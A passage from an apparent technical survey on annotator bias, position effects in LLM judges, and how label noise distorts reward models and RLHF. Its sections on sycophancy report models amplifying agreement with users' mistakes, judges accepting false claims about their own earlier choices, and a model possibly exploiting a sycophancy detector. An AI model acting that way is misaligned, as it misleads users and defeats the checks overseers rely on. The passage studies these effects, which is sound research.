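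### Statistical calibration

An analyst can also adjust for differences between annotators after collection. For pairwise labels, a model with terms for each annotator $j$ could be

$$\eta = a_j\,(q_L - q_R) + (b_j + g_j h)(f_L - f_R) + p_j + \beta_1 y_{t-1}$$

where $h$ is the time since the session or project began. The term $b_j$ is the annotator's usual extra weight on a feature compared with the group, and $g_j$ is how fast that weight changes. The last term is carry-over from the previous choice of side, as before.

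The data can show that one annotator cares more about length than the others, but not how much everyone should care. Any taste the whole group shares becomes part of the latent scores. This kind of calibration therefore moves each annotator's judgments toward the group's average, which is useful only if the developer wants that average as the standard.

#### Shrinkage and PEBS

Separate terms for each annotator are unreliable when people supply few labels. Shrinkage deals with this by moving each estimate toward the group average, and moving it further when there is less evidence:

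$$\hat\theta_j = \omega_j\,\theta_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\theta^{\text{group}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the true variance between annotators and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of annotator $j$'s own estimate. Suppose an annotator chooses the left answer in 60% of evenly matched pairs, which implies a lean of 0.41. Across annotators, leans average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 20 comparisons, $\omega_j$ is 0.16 and the adjusted lean is 0.07. After 200, they rise to 0.66 and 0.27.

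Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to ratings. The method takes a reward model's score $r$ for an answer and predicts the rating that annotator $j$ would give it:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j r + \beta_j + \text{noise}$$

The offset $\beta_j$ captures how generous the annotator is, and the slope $\alpha_j$ captures how strongly their ratings respond to the reward model's score. Raj tested the method on the 0-to-100 ratings of 1,394 people in PRISM. With one slope and offset for everyone, the typical prediction error was 25.52 points. Separate estimates for each person lowered it to 23.73, and shrinkage lowered it further to 23.33, 8.58% below the shared version. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which reduced the error by 7.46% on their own.

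The method needs at least five ratings per person to outperform the shared version, and it does worse with about three. It also made predictions less accurate for 28.1% of people. Shrinkage most affects people who supply few ratings, so Raj warns that it could hide unusual views in underrepresented groups.

Pairwise labels gain much less from shrinkage because the offset cancels in a comparison, just as general severity does. Only the slope remains, and a positive slope cannot change which answer has the higher predicted rating. The reward model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly both with and without shrinkage. On MultiPref, a dataset of ordinal preferences, the method reduced the error by only 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted 17.96%.

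#### Why a fixed term cannot repair drift

A fixed offset corrects only an annotator's average error over the whole period. If someone rates answers six points too high in the morning and six points too low in the evening, their average offset is zero, so the method leaves both errors in place.

Fixed terms for pairwise labels have the same limitation. Suppose the weight an annotator gives to length rises from 0 at the start of a project to 0.8 by the end. For two equally good answers that differ by one unit of length, the chance of choosing the longer one rises from 50% to 69%. A fixed weight of 0.4 predicts 60% throughout, which is too high at the start and too low at the end.

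Raj also fitted the method to earlier ratings and tested it on later ones. The gain was 7.55%, close to the original 8.58%, so annotators' scales seem to have been fairly stable over that period. This does not rule out drift in longer projects.

The time term $g_j h$ can model a steady change. But if the models' answers become longer during the project while every annotator also increasingly prefers longer answers, an analyst needs anchors to separate the two trends fully, because the answers in anchors stay the same. The term is also linear, so it poorly describes tiredness that builds up and then fades after a break. An analyst could use the time since the last break instead.

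### A plan for 2,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer wants to compare four models on four types of prompt and can pay for 2,000 judgments. One plan is to have 20 annotators each do two sessions of 50 comparisons, on different days.

| Type of comparison | Per session | Total | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 4 | 160 | Practice, left out of the analysis |
| Main | 36 | 1,440 | 720 pairs, each judged by two people |
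| Anchor | 6 | 240 | Pairs with a clearly better answer, three early and three late |
| Repeat | 4 | 160 | Test-retest agreement |
| All | 50 | 2,000 | |

The four models form six pairings, which across four prompt types gives 24 combinations, each with 30 main pairs. The two annotators who judge a pair see its responses in opposite orders. Each annotator gets the main pairs in a separate random order and cannot skip a pair and return to it later.

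A Williams design is unnecessary here. After the warm-ups, the 40 sessions contain 1,800 transitions from one comparison to the next. If the prompt types are equally common, each of the 16 possible transitions between types will occur about 110 times by chance.

The protocol uses six anchor pairs in two sets of three. In the first session, half of the annotators see one set early and the other late, while the rest do the reverse. Everyone switches for the second session. Each pair therefore gets both early and late labels, and nobody sees an anchor twice on the same day.

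In the first session, the repeats are main pairs that first appeared at least 20 comparisons earlier. In the second session, they are pairs from the first session. The two answers switch sides when a pair is repeated.

A session lasts about 66 minutes if each comparison takes 79 seconds, as in the earlier study of written answers. Annotators take a five-minute break after the 25th comparison. All the judgments together take about 44 hours, plus breaks and training.

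The plan can measure some effects much better than others:

- The share of left choices in the main comparisons has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points overall. For one annotator it is about 12 points, so individual leans need shrinkage.
- The anchors have an 80% chance of revealing a fall in accuracy from 95% early in the session to 84% late. A lapse rate of about 25% would cause such a fall.
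- If annotators repeat 70% of their choices, the margin of error on that figure is about seven points.
- The analysis has an 80% chance of detecting carry-over between sides if it creates a gap of about seven points. It would probably miss an effect as small as the asylum judges'.
- Each pairing of models has 240 labels, which gives a margin of error of at least six points on the win rate.

Warm-ups, anchors and repeats use 28% of the budget. A developer who mainly wants to train a reward model might prefer to collect one label on each of 1,440 different pairs, with the responses placed on random sides. That design would cover more material but give less information about how much annotators disagree on individual pairs.

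The log should contain the following for every comparison:

- a pseudonym for the annotator, their team or vendor, and the session number
- the prompt, its type, both answers and the models that wrote them
- the side of each answer, the comparison's place in the session, and whether it was a warm-up, main, anchor or repeat item
- the times at which the pair appeared and the annotator submitted a choice, along with any breaks
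- the original response, including ties, "cannot judge" and strength of preference
- any changes of choice before submission, since Gooding and colleagues found that these were related to agreement between annotators
- the versions of the guidelines and the interface
- the annotator's recent work on other projects, especially with distressing material, and a short rating of tiredness and mood at the start and end of each session

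The last item is sensitive, so annotators should be free to decline it, and their managers should not see the answers. Two sessions are too few to reveal guideline drift, but a project that lasts for months could check for it by repeating close pairs every few weeks.

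## Model judges in place of people

A model judge is a language model that compares two answers in place of a person. It does not get tired. If the developer sends each comparison as a separate call with a fresh context, earlier comparisons can't influence later ones, so the carry-over term $c$ is zero and the judge's sensitivity doesn't change during a session. Its standard also stays the same from March to October if the model version and the prompt don't change.

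The position term $p$ remains, because the model still receives one answer before the other.

### The reversal test

Researchers measure position effects in model judges as they do in people, by showing each pair again in reverse order. The test works better with models because, in a fresh context, the first showing can't influence the second.

The test measures consistency, described earlier, and direction, which is how often the first slot wins both times minus how often the second slot does. *PRIMEAPE* reports both for twelve judges on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. The table shows six of the judges.

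| Judge | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

For the remaining pairs, the verdict changed between a tie and a choice. Qwen3-32B has almost no net bias toward either position, yet nearly a third of its verdicts changed when the order was swapped. Two-thirds of those changes involved a tie, so the order mostly affected whether it chose a winner.

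On average, the judges favored the first slot on all five criteria. Consistency was between 62% and 66% for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety, and 70% for overall quality. Some of the changes in verdict may be random, since *PRIMEAPE* collected only one response per prompt and did not check how often verdicts change when the order stays the same.

### Newer judges and harder tasks

Some newer models show almost no net preference for either slot. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of first-slot verdicts was from one half. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 exceeded the five-point limit that the researchers had predicted for them. The measure captures only net preference, so a judge could score zero while contradicting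 itself on many pairs.

Long answers seem to be harder to judge consistently. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same slot after the two answers were swapped, and so changed its preferred answer, for 46.0% of pairs in one dataset and 55.6% in another. GPT-4o-mini did so for 78.7% of pairs in the first dataset. A judge that chose at random would pick the same slot twice half the time, so close pairs alone cannot explain the 78.7% rate. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after the swap on 31.4% of comparisons on average, and the best judge did so on 24.4%.

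The direction of the effect can change with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated a position term for each of three judges from swapped pairs of summaries, and all three favored the summary shown second. If these terms are in log-odds, the judges would choose the first of two equally good summaries at the following rates.

| Judge | Position term | First slot chosen, equal quality |
|---|---|---|
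| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 9% |

GPT-4o-mini favored the first slot in *PRIMEAPE*, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in *Reliability without Validity*. An effect of 2.35 could produce such a small gap if one answer in every pair led by nearly five units, but the different tasks and prompts are at least as likely to explain it. A developer should therefore measure the position effect on their own pairs, with their own prompt.

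Researchers disagree about whether close pairs cause position effects. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six small models, including GPT-5.4 nano and mini, on choosing the better of two texts, and found position effects mostly where the human scores were close. Gao and colleagues found no systematic difference in consistency between translations on which all three annotators agreed and those on which only two did. The first study defines difficulty by how close the scores are, and the second by how many annotators agree. Annotators can disagree because two answers are nearly equal, but also because they weigh large differences in opposite ways.

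Overall results can be stable even when individual verdicts are not. When *AgentLens* (2026) swapped the sides in a comparison of coding agents running on Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, each of its five metrics still favored the same agent. *AgentLens* deliberately chose a pair with a wide quality gap, so this doesn't show that rankings of closely matched models are stable.

### Combining the two verdicts

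A developer who has run both orders must decide what to do when the two verdicts disagree. In the earlier case, answer A leads by 0.5 in log-odds and the position effect is 1, so A wins 81.8% of the time in the first slot and 37.8% in the second.

- *Averaging the two orders* implies a lead of 0.40, as random sides did. Counting each contradiction as a tie, worth half a win, gives the same result.
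- *Discarding contradictions* keeps only 42% of the pairs, and A wins 73.1% of those, which implies a lead of 1.0.

Averaging therefore understates the lead, while discarding doubles it. If the two calls have independent errors, the doubling is exact and does not depend on the position effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{A wins twice})}{P(\text{B wins twice})} = e^{(d+p)+(d-p)} = e^{2d}$$

An analyst can halve the resulting log-odds to recover the true lead $d$. This does not work for a judge that always returns its most likely verdict, because its errors are not random. Its verdicts in the two orders conflict whenever the lead is smaller than the position effect, so discarding conflicting verdicts removes all the close pairs. If the judge provides probabilities, averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives $d$ and keeps every pair.

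Counting contradictory verdicts as ties can leave few comparisons with a winner. In *WARP* (2026), which used a panel of five judges, tie rates after this step ranged from 46% to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek v3.2, though some of those ties may be genuine.

The results also depend on when the verdicts from the two orders are combined. Gao and colleagues had judges compare translations on faithfulness, fluency and style, then derived an overall winner. Reconciling the two orders separately for each criterion gave results close to the original method. Deriving a winner from each order first and then reconciling the winners did substantially worse, probably because one contradiction then cancels the verdicts on criteria where both orders agreed.

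In pilot tests for *EduBench*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025) found significant position bias in pairwise judging, so they scored one answer at a time instead. However, single scores are affected by differences in how severe judges are overall, which cancel out when a judge compares two answers.

#### How much correction changes final scores

Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, used five models to compare student essays, then fitted a score to each essay. Reversing the order of the essays changed between 10.4% and 51.4% of the judgments. They treated contradictory judgments as ties and measured the final scores' agreement with human grades using a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

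| Judge, on essays by English learners | Judgments changed by reversal | Agreement without correction | Agreement with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51.4% | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 0.648 | 0.645 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 0.664 | 0.658 |

On a second set of essays, the change never exceeded 0.009. Correction clearly helped only the two least consistent judges, and it doubled the number of calls.

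Bad labels do unusually little harm in this task. If the 5,000 sampled comparisons cover the essays on a single topic, each essay appears dozens of times, in both slots, and most of the position effect averages out. The scoring network also takes the essay text as input, which helps it compensate for bad labels. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so these small gains do not show that a reward model would be affected as little.

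### Several comparisons in one context

To save money, developers often put many items in one prompt, which can bring carry-over back. In the most direct test, *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compared verdicts on items in a batch with verdicts on the same items alone. Even after a majority vote over fifteen random batches, 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions differed from the single-item verdicts.

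By editing one of the model's responses, Xie and Alanwar found that the effect came from both the model's earlier verdicts and the text of neighboring items. Shuffling a batch nine times and taking the majority verdict still left 52–60% of the flipped verdicts. Shuffling cannot remove the influence of the other items in the prompt, because every shuffle contains the same items.

A small influence on scores can flip many decisions, since the flip rate grows with the square root of the variance that the context adds. Suppose the judge's underlying scores follow a bell curve and it passes the top half of the items. If context accounts for 1% of the variance, the judge will give opposite verdicts on about 4.5% of the items when it sees them in two different batches. If context accounts for 4%, it will do so on about 9%.

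Other tests show that earlier context can shift a model's judgments toward it or away from it. According to *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a 2024 study found a contrast effect, in which models gave documents lower relevance scores after highly relevant ones. In *AMEL* (2026), judgments shifted toward the tone of earlier conversation turns when that tone suited the item and away from it when it didn't. The position of those turns in the conversation made no difference. Carry-over in people should fade after a few items, so a check that relies on fading could miss this effect in a model.

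These tests used judgments of single items, so part of the effect could cancel out in a pairwise comparison. However, a verdict of "A" on one comparison could still make "A" more or less likely on the next.

Earlier judgments can also enter a judge's context by accident. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that a previous score may stay attached to a revised answer as metadata, or arrive as a label from an earlier stage of the pipeline. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) adds a scored example on purpose, to give the judge a steadier scale. The judge sees the same example with all four candidate answers to a prompt, so much of any shift it causes in the scores should cancel when the developer ranks the answers.

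Asking about several criteria at once has less consistent effects. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, with a larger drop for the smaller judge. In *PRIMEAPE*, using a separate call for each criterion made almost no difference on average, and reduced agreement with people when the judge also had to explain its verdicts. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt and caching the shared instructions to avoid most of the extra cost.

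### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

In the choice-blindness experiment, people did not notice most of the times their choices were swapped. Wu adapted it to test fifteen models. Each model chose between the two answers in each of 200 pairs from HH-RLHF and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger.

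Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. Wu then repeated the test with the first response cut to just "A" or "B". Acceptance rose significantly in four models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted the statement. Wu concludes that some models detect the switch by checking it against their earlier reasoning, while others reread the answers.

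In a third condition, Wu correctly told the model which answer it had chosen, but claimed that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. Wu excluded DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false statement about their choice.

A judge that makes each comparison in a single call never receives a second message, so these results do not apply to it directly. They matter when a user or other models reply to the judge's verdict, or when the prompt reveals which answer the developer prefers.

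Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their first preference was weak. But "weak" here means that the model had chosen the answer the human annotator rejected, which does not measure the model's confidence.

The test covered fifteen models. The newest were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the others were DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Command-A, Llama 3.3 70B, two Llama 4 models, two Mistral models and three Qwen models. None is a current flagship, and the results differed too much from model to model to be a basis for predicting how a newer judge would behave. The experiment is cheap enough for developers to repeat on any model they plan to use.

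### How much of the baseline problem remains

Model judges remove the effects of tiredness and mood and make position effects much easier to measure, but they are still biased toward features of the answers, and a single judge applies the same bias to every label. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, compared with 60.2% for people. When the annotator called a tie but the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge also favored the related model's answers, by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points.

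Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. When one of the five best judges disagreed with the human label, another of the five also disagreed 69% of the time, compared with 38% across all comparisons. A majority vote of the five agreed with the human labels slightly less often than the best single judge did.

The human labels may also be biased. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. The better models' answers may have appeared more often as A, or the annotators may have leaned toward A. If they did, a judge with the same lean would look more accurate than it is. For example, if people choose the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a judge that always chooses the first agrees with them 60% of the time, while an unbiased judge agrees only 50% of the time.

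Training a judge on flawed human labels can make a bias stronger. Suppose tired annotators chose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and a judge learned this tendency exactly. If the judge always returns its most likely verdict, it will choose the longer answer every time, and it will keep doing so after the annotators have rested. It will have perfect test-retest agreement and pass the reversal test, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't change which one is longer.

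Developers also use model verdicts as training labels for other models. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list position bias and self-preference among the weaknesses of this method. Running each comparison in both orders addresses only position bias. A developer can check whether a judge has learned a preference for length by testing it on pairs of responses that experts consider equally good but that differ in length, and comparing its choices with those of rested annotators.

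## What reward models and model rankings take from distorted labels

A reward model scores one answer at a time. Its input does not include which side of the screen the answer was on, what the annotator had read before it, or how late in the session the comparison came, so it can learn only properties of the text from the labels.

Errors unrelated to content, such as favoring the response on the left when sides are assigned at random, do limited damage. The reward model can only average over them, which shrinks the differences between its scores. Errors that depend on content, such as tired annotators giving extra weight to length, are more serious. The reward model cannot distinguish them from real preferences, so they become part of the reward.

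### Scores that shrink and scores that tilt

If annotators judge a pair many times, training pushes the difference between the two scores toward the log-odds of their pooled choices:

$$r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B) \approx \ln\frac{\bar p}{1 - \bar p}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the share of labels that favor answer A, averaged over sides, sessions and annotators' states. The table shows the score difference that a perfect fit would give the longer of two answers under three kinds of error, whose sizes are invented.

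| Error in the labels | Longer answer leads by 3 | Longer answer leads by 1 | Equal quality | Shorter answer leads by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Left lean of 1, random sides | 2.61 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 20% lapses | 1.83 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Extra weight of 0.4 on length | 3.40 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The bias toward the left answer and the lapses leave every pair in the right order. The extra weight on length creates a preference between equal answers and reverses the last pair.

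Labeling errors unrelated to content can distort scores as well as shrink them. If one model's answers always appear on the left, a reward model learns annotators' bias toward the left as a preference for that model's style. If annotators lapse more often on long answers, score differences between long answers shrink more than those between short ones. Most pairs also have only one label, so a large network may memorize individual mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns about this tendency.

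### Evaluators that learn the order

Some evaluators take both answers as input and judge them together, so they can learn from the order of the answers. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes a case from an earlier version of the paper. The evaluator was a small network that took as input the internal activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer. Such a language model passes each token through the same layers several times. Kirin trained the evaluator on 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF to pick the answer that people had preferred.

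The first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy for the evaluator. The two answers came in random order during training, but the preferred answer always came first in the test. When Kirin reran the test on 8,552 pairs, accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred answer first and 19.2% with it second. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator picked the first answer in both orders.

Let $s(A, B)$ be the evaluator's score when A comes first, with a positive score meaning that A wins. Kirin splits it into two parts:

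$$\text{content} = \frac{s(A,B) - s(B,A)}{2}, \qquad \text{order} = \frac{s(A,B) + s(B,A)}{2}$$

The content and order parts of the score are the same half-difference and half-sum that separate quality from position in people's choices. The order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. Suppose the content part favors the preferred answer by 0.8 and the order part favors the first answer by 1.2. A positive score means the evaluator chooses the first answer. The score is 2.0 when the preferred answer comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so the first answer wins both times. With only the content part, the evaluator was right in 64.7% of pairs.

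Kirin's check for order effects in the first version could not detect a general lean toward the first answer. Kirin had swapped the answers in 100 pairs and found a seemingly reassuring correlation of −0.94 between the scores in the two orders, but adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation. Scoring every pair in both orders revealed the lean. The table shows the evaluator after each pass through the training data.

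| Training pass | Accuracy, preferred answer first | Accuracy, random order | Accuracy of the content part | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 61.4% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 57.1% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 61.1% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The fall after the second pass occurred because the evaluator was becoming less biased toward the first answer, while its use of content improved slightly. The fall was wrongly described in the first version as a collapse in accuracy.

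The evaluator could not have learned this bias from the annotators, because the order in training was random. With random order, training does not reinforce such a bias, but one can still appear partway through.

If a developer instead trains an evaluator on answers in their original positions, it can learn the annotators' lean toward one side. This can help if the developer then runs the evaluator in both orders. In the earlier example, with a true lead of 0.5 and a left lean of 0.4, doing so would recover the full lead, whereas a reward model that isn't given the answers' positions would learn a lead of 0.48. If the developer runs the evaluator in only one order, the result still includes the lean.

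A network can also be built so that answer order cannot bias its score. Kirin later trained one whose score is half the difference between its outputs for the two orders, so swapping the answers only flips the score's sign. It picked the preferred answer in 65.6% of pairs, compared with 64.9% for a network that scored each answer separately. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.0 to 1.4 points, so scoring the answers together improved accuracy little, if at all.

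*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives a statistical argument for scoring answers separately. Suppose there are $K$ answers and every pair has the same number of labels. A reward model estimates each answer's score from all $K-1$ comparisons involving it, while an unrestricted pairwise evaluator learns each pair separately. The upper bound on the evaluator's largest error is greater than the reward model's by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$, or roughly three for nine answers. This factor compares theoretical bounds rather than measured errors, and the argument assumes that one score per answer can describe people's preferences.

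### Swapping labels on purpose

No published experiment appears to have compared reward models trained on labels from tired and rested annotators. Researchers have instead corrupted labels artificially. Wu randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. These swaps stand in for order and state effects, but they most closely resemble lapses, since swapping 10% of labels has the same effect as answering 20% of comparisons at random.

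Wu trained two networks, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion), on each version of the data and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. The reward margin (the average score of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones) fell to half its original size at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma, which correspond to lapse rates of about 33% and 65%.

Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, and random swaps leave the better answer ahead, on average, until half the labels are wrong. A developer who monitors accuracy alone could therefore miss a large drop in the margin between scores. Wu found that statistical tests could detect the corruption, but the tests required a clean model for comparison or several training runs.

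Wu's results are also consistent with random errors shrinking scores without biasing them. As the swap rate rose to 50%, the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39.0% to almost zero, and the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence did not rise.

If a reward model fit its labels perfectly, randomly swapping 25% of them would halve the score difference for very close pairs, and a lower swap rate would halve it for pairs with a larger difference. DeBERTa's halving point of 16.3% is consistent with this, but Gemma's 32.6% is too high, so the score difference must also depend on how a network trains. Neither figure is therefore a safe limit for other reward models. Wu also estimates that 10–15% of the original HH-RLHF labels were already noisy, and tested no network as large as those that developers typically use.

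#### Swaps on close pairs

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels by margin, choosing the pairs with the smallest margins in one version and the largest in another. Swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both networks, while swapping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa differed from its clean version on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin swaps, 23% after the large-margin swaps, and 20% after 30% of labels were swapped at random.

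This matters because order and annotator state also affect close pairs most. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas annotators who stopped reading would get only half of them wrong. The experiment is therefore closer to a consistent bias that reverses close choices than to tiredness, and it probably overstates the harm from lapses in attention.

#### Effects on the answers people would see

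In best-of-N selection, a language model writes $N$ answers and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to select among them, and graded the selections with the clean model. The clean model's selections improved the grade by 0.335. With 50% of labels swapped, selection did no better than picking an answer at random.

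That last result is expected, since labels swapped half the time contain no information about preference. Yet even this reward model's scores for the answers it selected kept rising as $N$ grew, so a developer who saw only those scores would think the answers were improving. The grading model was also trained on HH-RLHF, so its grades would favor any bias in the original labels. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning.

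*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models trained on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Replacing half the labels with arbitrary ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 84.3% to 75.7%. Noise that shifted labels along the scale had less effect, leaving average accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. This suggests that reward models lose less accuracy when annotators overstate or understate a preference than when they lapse and answer arbitrarily.

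### How optimization enlarges a small tilt

After training a reward model, developers train the language model to write answers that score well. They usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

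$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}$$

An extra reward of $\Delta r$ for one answer therefore multiplies its odds against another by $e^{\Delta r/\kappa}$.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this to their example of strained annotators, whose influence moves the pooled preference for the more validating of two equal answers from 50% to 53%. The reward difference rises by

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.12$$

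With a penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the validating answer by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. The table shows the effect of other penalties and of how often the starting model gave the validating answer.

| KL penalty | Factor on the odds | Share if it started at 50% | Share if it started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 27% |
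| 0.05 | 11 | 92% | 55% |
| 0.02 | about 400 | 99.8% | 98% |

At a penalty of 1, the optimized model reproduces the annotators' 53% preference. Weaker penalties amplify that slight preference. These figures describe the theoretical optimum, and training usually stops well before reaching it. The effect of a given penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards.

Real differences in quality grow in the same way. If the validating answer is worse by 0.5, it still trails by 0.38 after its bonus of 0.12, and with a penalty of 0.1, that gap multiplies its odds by 0.02. The bias therefore matters most when the model can choose between answers of similar quality, which is common for tone and style.

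Uniform shrinkage is easier to correct. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by it. If lapses shrink close leads by 20%, a developer can offset this by lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.08. But correcting for random error this way also magnifies any directional bias in the rewards.

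#### The case of sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, is the best-studied example of this process. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when optimization makes it more common. Suppose a share $w$ of the starting model's answers to a prompt agree with the user's mistake. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\kappa}$ over those answers and $m_0$ the average over answers that correct the mistake. Optimization changes the share that agree by

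$$\frac{w(1-w)(m_1 - m_0)}{w\,m_1 + (1-w)\,m_0}$$

The share rises if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the model starts out correcting the mistake almost every time, $w(1-w)$ is close to zero and the share rises little. With a ratio of 3.3 between the two averages, an agreement rate of 1% would rise only to about 3%.

When optimization is weak, the direction depends simply on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues trace this to the labels through the average log-odds with which annotators prefer agreeing answers to correcting ones. Winning most comparisons is not enough. Suppose agreement wins 55% of the labels in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% in the tenth. The average log-odds are

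$$\frac{9 \times 0.20 - 2.94}{10} \approx -0.11$$

so the reward model would favor correction overall. Strong optimization is harder to predict because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can dominate $m_1$.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a response. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

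The experiment supports the claim that reward affects behavior, but doesn't show why the reward models gave agreement higher scores. Sycophancy also depends on what the user believes, whereas strained annotators might favor validation regardless. The mathematics would be the same in both cases if the annotators' condition does change their labels.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. It subtracts $\kappa \ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of agreeing answers whenever that quantity is positive. If every agreeing answer had a bonus of exactly 0.12 and agreeing and non-agreeing answers were otherwise alike, the correction would be 0.12. The method requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the language model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

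The same correction would be difficult to apply to warmth. It makes sense to block any increase in agreement with false statements, but people may want a model to become warmer. The developer would need to know how much of the bonus for warmth came from the annotators' condition, which can't be determined from the labels.

### Losses built for random flips

Several training losses try to compensate for bad labels. Many of them extend direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robust version that assumes a known share $\epsilon$ of labels has flipped:

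$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

The first term is the usual loss for the recorded choice, and the second is the loss for the opposite choice. If a share $\bar p$ of the labels favors an answer, this loss acts as if the share were

$$\frac{\bar p - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

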